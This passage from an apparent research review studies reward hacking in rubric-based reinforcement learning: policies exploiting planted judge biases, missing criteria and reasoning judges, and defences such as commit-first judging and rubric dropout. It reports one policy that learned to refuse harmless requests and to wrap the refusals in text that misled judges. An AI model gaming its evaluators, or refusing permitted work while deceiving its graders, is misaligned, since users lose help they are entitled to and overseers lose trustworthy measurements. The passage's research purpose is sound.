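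The results also make the HealthBench scores harder to interpret. The policy trained with the strong judge scored much higher on HealthBench's criteria, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower than the original model's (4.41 compared with 4.64). Criteria that reward inclusion make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight. Scores on a second rubric, even one written by physicians, can therefore improve only because both rubrics leave out the same things.

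The trained policy lost overall quality in all four runs, but the loss was less than half as large with the strong judge as with the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether adding more "avoid this" criteria would have prevented the decline, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause.

### How soon a policy finds a planted bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many weaknesses at once and nobody knows them all, so researchers can't say when the policy found a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known weakness. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training score is

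$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. The four features tested were certain words, a tone of well-wishing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two task sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, for a total of eight settings.

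To date the start of reward hacking, they required two things to happen together. The average gap between the biased and clean scores had to pass a threshold, and the feature had to appear in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and took the step that came up most often. The start dates for the six settings with reward hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478:

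| Tasks | Planted bias | Start of reward hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The date for the layout bias is the least certain, since other thresholds put it as late as step 443.

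The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid G)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid G))}{P(B\mid \text{not }G)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not }G))}$$

Here $B$ means that the answer has the feature, and $G$ means that its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others had the feature, the odds ratio would be 2.25. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

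Within each set of tasks, the policy found a bias sooner the higher its odds ratio was. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a feature that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common even without the bonus, which gives the bonus more chances to take effect. If the feature tends to appear in poor answers, as self-praise did, the clean score discourages it, and the policy takes longer to find cases where the bonus outweighs the lower clean score. None of the observed ratios was far above 1, so the biases found quickly were mostly ones that did not interfere with good answers. Six runs of one small model are too few to establish a general rule, although the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

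No reward hacking appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the layout bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available. Egashira and colleagues found that rare trigger phrases often vanished before their policy could learn to use them. If no hacking appears in a run of a few hundred steps, the judge may be sound, or the run may have been too short for the policy to find the judge's blind spots.

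Once the policy had discovered a bias, its use of that bias grew more slowly if the feature was harder to produce. The layout bias spread most slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the layout correctly in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%.

A bias that a policy discovered later could still do more harm. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained on clean scores reached 47.4. The policy with the tone bias ended at 43.2. The policy with the self-praise bias discovered its bias nearly 400 steps later but ended lower, at 36.1. The damage did not always show up on general benchmarks. After training on VerInstruct, the policy with the self-praise bias scored eight points lower than the untrained model on an instruction-following test, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, rose from 10.3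 to 10.5.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the clean scores. In four of the six runs, the best version placed the start within the range of dates from the 12 pairs of thresholds, and in the other two it missed that range by five or six steps. But a planted bias adds something to the answers that the agent can find and count. A policy that exploits a blind spot may only leave something out, and CHERRL didn't test whether the agent would notice an omission.

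### When the reference judge is fooled too

These methods work only if the policy has not learned to fool the reference judge as well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition can fail. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, as their reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the reference judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

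Training against judges that didn't reason led to familiar reward hacking. The policies earned nearly perfect training scores, while their reference scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, and the reference score rose especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. Taken alone, those curves suggest that reasoning prevents reward hacking.

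The researchers then read the answers and found that the highest-scoring policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary, harmless requests and to surround the refusal with text that misled judges into rating it as the right response. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The reference score had risen because the policy had become better at misleading judges.

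Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also overrated the outputs when it judged the policy on Arena-Hard. The policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on that benchmark.

The judges' accuracy on fixed answers did not predict how the policies trained with them would score with the reference judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference, a judge with 14 billion parameters and no reasoning scored 87.8, while a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet the policies trained with the less accurate judge scored far higher with the reference judge. Reasoning alone was not enough to produce this result. When the researchers trained a reasoning judge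 of the same size on scores alone, without the reference judge's written reasoning, its agreement was almost the same, at 85.1, but its policies fooled only the judge they were trained with. One explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference also acquires its weaknesses, so the same answers fool both.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a list of criteria would protect a judge that doesn't reason. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each request in advance, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when it scored the policy. With the rubrics, the judge's agreement with the reference rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it in much the same way.

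This experiment also casts some doubt on the good record of GPT-OSS-120B in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their runs had ended by step 475, whereas the deceptive strategy in this experiment took hold several hundred steps later. The two studies differ in policy, tasks and batch size, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. But even if the exploitation rate doesn't rise over a few hundred steps, it could still rise in a longer run.

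### Training on criteria chosen after reading the answer

Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. used a fixed rubric for each task. The judges that Liu et al. trained had general rules or a fixed rubric. These experiments therefore show that policies exploit judges' errors and missing criteria, but they don't directly show that a policy learns to influence which criteria a judge chooses.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. The policy again fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, partly by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requirements and mark down the other answer for missing them. The policy's answer therefore changed what the judge checked, which corresponds to the second source of gain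 in the formal model. However, the judges did not write an explicit list of criteria, and the researchers did not measure how much this tactic contributed to the score.

Some studies train policies on answer-dependent criteria, but they report how good the policy became, not whether it exploited the judge. Hu and colleagues found that a policy trained with an answer-first judge did worse than one trained with a criteria-first judge. The policy may have exploited the answer-first judge, or it may have done worse because that judge wrote inconsistent lists of criteria for different answers.

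*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for answer-dependent criteria. Its judge reads two answers, describes how they differ, and writes weighted criteria from those differences. It then compares the answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. In training, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with one drawn at random from the same group. On five public benchmarks, the policy averaged 71.3, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored answers one at a time and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. Most of the improvement over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark.

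The same judge was also more accurate on RewardBench 2 when it wrote criteria after comparing the answers (90.7%) than when it saw only the request (86.2%). Hu and colleagues had found the opposite on that benchmark. Since Jia and colleagues apply one list to both answers, inconsistent lists may have lowered accuracy more in the earlier experiment than reading the answers first did.

It is unknown whether the policy learned to steer the criteria. Jia and colleagues concede that a judge that sees both answers may form a preference before it writes its list of criteria, and their design can't fully rule this out. Their training run lasted only 149 steps, and three of the six planted biases in CHERRL took longer than that to take hold. They also trained a much larger policy, which might find weaknesses faster or more slowly than a small one.

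*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises criteria based on a whole group of answers. The policy writes eight video scripts for a request. If all eight fully meet a criterion, a language model replaces it with one that targets a remaining difference in quality. The judge then scores the same eight scripts again before the policy learns from them. Each revision replaces at most three criteria. Unlike DR Tulu's selection rule, *RARE* keeps criteria that every answer fails.

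Policies trained with revised criteria averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for those trained with fixed rubrics. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy wrote which, and the majority preferred the revised-criteria policy in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy in 13. The human comparison matters because GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and gave the main scores. Revising criteria doesn't guarantee an improvement, since DR Tulu's method, which also revises them, averaged 70.4 when adapted to the same task.

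The result also depended on the wording of the new criteria. It was 75.8 when they rewarded the absence of an observed flaw, 74.0 when they rewarded a desired quality, and 74.6 with a mixture of the two. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that rubrics reward inclusion too much and penalize faults too little, although the tasks in the two studies have little in common.

Replacing a criterion that every script meets could open a new blind spot, because the policy no longer loses anything by failing it. Tian and colleagues checked for this and found that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements, but they did not test a policy that would gain by dropping those requirements. Another limit, which *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, is that criteria revised during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

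Researchers can't directly apply the exploitation rate to a judge that writes a new list of criteria for every answer. The rate counts a criterion as newly credited if the judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, which requires the judge to use the same criterion both times. The list swap described earlier could replace it. If answers increasingly scored higher on their own lists than on other answers' lists during training, while a reference score for quality stayed flat, the policy would be learning to influence what the judge examines.

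## Forcing a judge or a physician to consider alternatives

An obvious remedy for a judge that settles too early on what matters in an answer is to make it form or test another explanation. Psychologists have tested this remedy on people since at least the 1980s, and researchers have recently begun to test it on AI judges. The results depend heavily on what the person or AI judge is required to do.

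The table separates four remedies that people often treat as one. Its examples are the lawyer with abdominal pain, whose physician wrongly suspects cancer, and the savings question, in which the user gave no interest rate.

| Remedy | Physician | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about bias | Attends a lecture on misleading first impressions | Reads an instruction not to be swayed by a confident tone |
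| Listing alternatives | Names two other diseases that could cause the pain | Names two ways the answer could be wrong |
| Seeking contrary evidence | Looks for signs that cancer would not explain | Looks for a step in the answer that the question does not support |
| Answering independently first | Reaches a diagnosis before reading a colleague's | Works out its own answer before using the one under review |

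Unlike a warning, the other remedies produce a list, a finding or an answer, so a supervisor or developer can at least check whether the evaluator carried out the step.

### Teaching physicians to watch for bias

The physician Pat Croskerry catalogued 32 biases that can affect diagnosis and proposed teaching students "cognitive forcing strategies", which are deliberate habits for countering particular biases. For example, a physician who finds one fracture on an X-ray would make a point of looking for a second.

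*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested this training on 191 senior medical students. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of them learned about two biases and practised countering them. The other 46 had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed cases in an exam.

In cases with two correct diagnoses, such as a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for a second diagnosis. In cases with only one, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second problem that didn't exist. When the correct diagnosis was an uncommon disease that resembled a common one, 45% of each group found it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

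The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the researchers assigned whole teaching groups by date, not at random. Nothing in the exam forced students to look for a second diagnosis, so the trial tested a habit they could forget or not realize a case called for. The result is less discouraging for AI judges than for medical schools, because a developer can build the step into a judge's procedure so that it happens every time.

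O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested something closer to a forced step in a randomised online trial, where medical professionals used a tool while solving cases designed to induce bias. A Monash Health (2020) review of ways to reduce bias describes what appears to be this trial and reports that the tool had no measurable effect. Interviews with doctors who thought aloud nevertheless suggested that it improved the quality of their thinking. An AI judge's explanation could likewise improve without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

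Several other trials had similar results. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* describes three randomised experiments, with novice, intermediate and experienced trainees. In all three, instructions to use both intuitive and analytical reasoning did not change the probability that trainees gave to the correct diagnosis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports an exception, a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases and how to counter them made fewer errors on cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. The researchers had designed those cases to provoke the errors covered by the training, so the benefit may not extend to ordinary patients.

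*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, is slightly more favourable to debiasing, calling its benefits inconsistent.

### Considering the opposite

A specific task can reduce bias more than a general appeal to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the two in two experiments. In one, participants assessed new evidence on social issues, which people tend to read as support for what they already believe. In the other, they tested an impression of someone's personality. Some participants received instructions to consider the opposite possibility, or materials that made it more noticeable. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.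 Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments. By analogy, asking a judge what would make the opposite verdict correct may work better than telling it to be objective.

The number of alternatives matters too. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. They had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had won. The researchers then asked some of these students for either two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. Finally, the students estimated how probable they would have considered the outcome if they had not known it:

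| Condition | Average probability of the stated outcome |
|---|---|
| No outcome given | 48% |
| Outcome given, no alternatives requested | 58% |
| Outcome given, two alternatives requested | 54% |
| Outcome given, ten alternatives requested | 68% |

Asking for ten alternatives made the bias worse. Asking for two may have reduced it slightly, but the difference from asking for none was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with 56 students showed the same pattern. Students who knew the outcome rated the other side's chances at 45% when asked for two alternatives and 24% when asked for ten.

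The researchers attribute the backfire to how difficult the task felt. People who struggle to find ten ways for the other side to win may conclude that there aren't many. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Participants thought of 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Thinking of 12 again increased the bias, except when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

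A language model can produce ten objections without any feeling of effort, so the effect may not carry over. But a judge reads its own output, so if it lists two serious flaws and then eight trivial ones to complete the list, it might treat the weak objections as evidence that the answer is sound. It could also count all ten and mark down a good answer. A developer can test for both errors by randomly varying how many flaws the judge must name and comparing its scores with a reference score.

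### Reflecting on a diagnosis in fixed steps

Deliberate reflection, a procedure developed by Silvia Mamede and colleagues, combines a list of alternatives with a search for contrary evidence. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a physician reads a case and gives an initial diagnosis. The physician then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any findings it predicts that are absent. Finally, the physician proposes other diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.

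The absent findings are particularly useful for detecting omissions. Someone who looks only at the symptoms a patient has can fit most of them to a wrong diagnosis. Asking what else the patient should have if that diagnosis were right draws attention to what the case description doesn't mention.

Two reviews cited in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* rank deliberate reflection among the most effective ways to improve diagnostic accuracy through better reasoning. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that reflection countered the effects of bias in first- and second-year residents. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that students diagnosed skin lesions more accurately after reflecting, but their confidence hardly changed, so it did not become a better guide to whether they were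 right.

Lambe, who led one of the two favourable reviews, later tested reflection on 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). The students diagnosed cases either by first impression or with a short or long reflection procedure. Neither procedure made them more accurate. The researchers had included the short one partly because the full procedure takes a lot of time.

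The results may be mixed because reflection helps only people who know enough to use it. Al Essa and colleagues stress that a lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to bias, and a student who has never learned the signs of cirrhosis won't notice that one is missing. The dermatology result shows that students can benefit, so the difference between students and physicians can't fully explain the mixed results. This suggests checking whether an AI judge can do the task at all before adding steps that prompt reflection.

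### Comparing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies also have a method for making analysts consider alternatives, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the pieces of evidence as rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The US and British governments both include ACH in their guidance for analysts.

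Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, and let the other half work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him. They knew how common each fact was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes's theorem, treating the 12 facts as independent.

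| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separates the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts more thorough but apparently no more accurate, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The neglected population shares mattered a great deal. The most probable tribe, the Conda, made up 30% of the population, and the evidence raised its probability to 46%. The evidence raised the Acanda's probability from 5% to 8%. Both probabilities rose by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, so an analyst who ignored the population shares would consider the two tribes about equally likely, when the Conda were actually nearly six times as likely.

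Another weakness of the rule for combining evidence is that it counts only evidence against an explanation. If six findings strongly support cirrhosis, one counts against it, and none bears on a rival disease, the rule favours the rival. A judge that scored answers only by counting objections would make a similar mistake. It would find little to object to in a vague answer, so a policy could learn to write vague answers.

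Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts based their conclusion purely on the contrary evidence, as the method requires, so the experiment tests ACH as analysts actually use it. Dhami and colleagues cite another study, of 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced ones. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgements.

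### When a judge has to answer first

The strongest result for AI judges comes from having them answer independently. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, first created a judge that a policy could easily exploit. A small model, Qwen3-4B, served as both, answering school mathematics problems and then judging its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, so it was usually wrong, which gave training many errors to make more persuasive.

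To measure the damage, Zhou compared each final answer with the known solution. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check, which Zhou calls a "hidden anchor". Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

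The wrong answers also misled judges that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers that Gemma-3-12B, a larger model from another company, accepted rose from 76% to 92%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Much of this comes from how lenient each judge was individually, although Zhou calls it a shared blind spot. Three judges with the same error rates would have passed about 47% even if their errors were independent. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%.

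Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict:

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Rate the answer shown | 89% |
| Recompute the result with the answer in view, and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write down its own result first, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer, then compare | 1.0% |

The last figure comes from 1,319 test problems and the others from 128. In the third procedure, the judge could see the answer under review throughout, so hiding it was not essential. Making the judge commit to its own result helped. However, the comparison changes both when the judge writes its result and when it can accept an answer, since it now writes its result earlier and can accept only if the two results match. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the order alone.

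The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, far more than it got right as a policy that could not reason first. The judge was able to reject most of the wrong answers but did not use that ability until the procedure required it. This makes it a favourable case for forcing a step, like that of a physician who knows the signs of cirrhosis but never looks for them.

### Why the error rate has a ceiling

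Zhou gives one limit for ordinary judges and another for judges that commit first. For an ordinary judge, let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate $p$ then exceeds the true accuracy by

$$p-A=(1-A)F-AM\;\le\;1-A$$

The limit holds because a judge can at worst accept every wrong answer. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the pass rate can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and after training the observed gap was 73.5 points. When Zhou let the policy reason, it got 84% right at the start, so the limit was 16 points, and the observed gap was about 9. This kind of judge is therefore most misleading on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

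For a judge that commits first, let $s$ be the share of problems that it solves correctly among those the policy gets wrong. If it commits independently of the policy's answer and accepts only exact matches, then

$$F\le 1-s$$

The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it gets the same wrong answer itself. If the correct result is 42 and the policy outputs 40, for example, the judge must also get 40 to accept it. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can therefore accept at most 7% of the wrong answers, and the observed rate was lower because the judge's mistakes seldom matched the policy's.

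Developers can also use this limit to test for anchoring. The judge that recomputed with the answer in view accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, about ten times the 7% limit, so it can't have worked independently. The test requires only the judge's own accuracy and a set of answers known to be wrong.

The ceiling offers little protection when the judge is weak. A judge that solves 60% of the problems could accept up to 40% of the wrong answers if it always made the same mistakes as the policy. Its mistakes also make it reject right answers, which penalises a policy that has learned to outperform its judge.

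Committing first also helped during training. When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions to decide the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds. With a Gemma policy, training against an ordinary judge inflated the judge's pass rate in three of five runs. This happened in none of the three runs against a judge that solved the problem first. The original policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the procedure stopped the exploitation without improving the answers.

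Results on programming tasks were weaker. In a test that involved no training, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far the share of chosen programs the judge passed exceeded the share that worked. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

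### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A stronger judge can have the same problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had one model write short programs and another, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge. The two highest-scoring programs in each batch served as the starting point for the next. Hidden tests, which did not affect the selection, showed whether the programs worked.

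One task was to merge number ranges that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3. Many programs also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. None of the visible tests would reveal the mistake. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel ran each condition twice:

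| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's program accepted badly formatted durations that it should have rejected. In one run, the writing model's programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's program, 0.667, while the overall score was 0.99. In the other run, their hidden-test score recovered to 0.958. On two further tasks, the writing model produced correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

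Gozel recommends first testing whether the judge can do the task, which cost a few pence per judge. Opus solved the range task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time, and only 4 of the 96 programs in its run misled it, even though it had not first committed to its own answer. A judge's ability on the particular task therefore mattered more than its general strength.

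The judge's success on the range task may have been partly luck. The judge wrote one solution per run and compared every program with it. If Opus solves the task only a third of the time, both runs would start from a correct solution about one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, but a developer who wants to rely on a committed solution should probably generate several and check whether they agree. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, because a model can repeat the same misconception.

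None of this is standard practice yet. Gozel examined the default settings and examples in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 judge configurations for tasks where committing to an answer makes sense required the judge to do so. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach with which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. All nine derive from one template and can be traced to it by a copied typo.

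### Tasks with more than one good answer

Committing to an answer first works best when a program can check whether two results match, but many requests have no single right answer. If a judge writes a recipe for chocolate cake and the policy writes one for lemon cake, the mismatch doesn't show which is good. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests committing to a rubric or to tests that a computer can run.

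The criteria-first judges of Hu and colleagues already commit to a rubric, but Zhou's ceiling does not apply to them. A judge that can write an excellent recipe can still leave food safety off its criteria, and it would then accept the raw-egg icing. RM-R1 does solve reasoning problems itself, but both answers are already in its input when it does so, and it doesn't have to decide by exact match.

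Even on a task that looks like arithmetic, a judge that commits to its own answer before reading another can overlook the same missing information as the answer it reviews. If the judge assumes 3% interest in the savings question, which doesn't give a rate, it will reject an answer that asks for the rate and accept any answer that also assumes 3%.

Radiologists face a similar choice about when to look at someone else's conclusion. Of the 1,269 errors in Brady's review, 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report and 5% from failing to consult earlier images. Ignoring all earlier material would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Reading the new image before the earlier material may avoid both kinds. An AI judge can likewise commit to its own view before using the answer under review, as in the third procedure of Zhou's experiment.

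### Asking the judge for rival flaws

For open-ended answers, a developer can require the judge to name possible flaws or to argue for the opposite verdict. Thinking of likely failures first seemed to help Gemini-3-Flash on safety cases. But the judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed the counterevidence and took one side anyway, so listing an alternative evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge gives it any weight. Naming a flaw probably has more effect if it changes what the judge is allowed to do next. For example, a judge that names a possible factual error could be required to check that fact before it gives a score.

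Another option is to have a second model argue the other side. Zhou cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which weak judges supervised stronger models better after a debate between two models than after advice from only one. A debate can expose a flaw the judge would never have named, if the opposing model notices it.

Alternatives that a judge generates itself are likely to share some of its omissions. *RubricBench* found that more rubrics from the same model did not make its verdicts more accurate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether two models could tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed an incomplete set of tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen wrong program as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. On programs like the ones they write themselves, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 0.64. On a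 small model's programs, they scored 0.89 and 0.79. The small model's mistakes may have been easier to spot, so the difference doesn't prove that models are blind to their own errors. But it does show that a model that spots another model's errors well may still do worse on its own.

*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore uses a judge from a different model family as a second check. Fixed rules flag suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output. The second judge then reviews the evidence and changes the score to zero if it finds the credit unsupported. It sees the first judge's score and reasons before deciding, so it could anchor on them. It also can only lower scores, so it cannot restore credit that the first judge wrongly denied.

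A forced step can also become predictable. In the earlier example, the judge always examines the same four of ten requirements, and the policy learns to meet those four and one other. If the judge must also test one possible flaw and always picks the same one, such as excessive length, the policy learns to avoid that flaw as its fifth requirement. It still scores 1.0 with a quality of 0.5. If the judge instead draws the extra check at random from the other six requirements, the policy passes it one time in six, and its expected score is $(4+1/6)/5$, or about 0.83.

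In Gozel's duration task, a fixed alternative became the target. The judge's own solution stayed the same throughout each run, and in one run the search settled on programs that were only as good as that solution. This happened within 12 rounds of selection, without any training of the model that wrote the programs. A judge that names new flaws for every answer is harder to predict, but a policy trained against it can gain by hiding its faults or by leaving a minor flaw for the judge to find. Zhou's training ran for only two rounds in most experiments, so it can't show what a policy would learn over hundreds of steps against a judge that must always consider an alternative.

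## Randomising, repairing and auditing the criteria

A developer can change the criteria instead of adding steps to the judge's procedure. They can vary which criteria count at each training step, find and fill gaps in the list, or check the policy against criteria it never trains on.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple way to vary the criteria, which takes one changed line of training code and no extra calls to the judge:

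1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the judge marks each one on every criterion.
2. A program randomly drops a chosen share of the criteria, such as half, but always keeps at least three.
3. The program scores all 16 answers on the criteria that remain.
4. At the next training step, the program makes a new selection.

Let $v_k$ be the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The score is then

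$$\tilde S=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The program scores all answers to a question on the same selection of criteria because GRPO compares the answers with each other. Suppose two identical answers both meet criterion 1 and fail criterion 2. If the program scored the first on criterion 1 and the second on criterion 2, they would get 1 and 0, and training would favour the first even though they are identical.

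The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, whose rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, gave the models a reference score on separate test questions with different criteria.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores diverged. For the largest model in medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same test answers climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter results. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is how far the training judge's score exceeds the reference score:

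| Field | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

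Dropping half the criteria raised the reference score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but the training judge still overrated the answers by about 38 points in medicine and 30 in science. Dropout hardly changed the best reference score a policy reached and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. A developer who can get reference scores regularly would do better to stop training when the score peaks, since the best science score without dropout was 10 points higher than the late score with dropout.

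The earlier argument for unpredictable checks doesn't explain this gain, because random selection helped there by reaching the six of ten requirements that the fixed list left unexamined. Here the fixed list is the whole rubric, and a random half of equally weighted criteria gives the same score on average as all of them, so any benefit must come from the variation around that average.

*Rubric Dropout* offers an explanation along these lines. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ exceeds the average for its group. If the program drops each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's total lead over the group has

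$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

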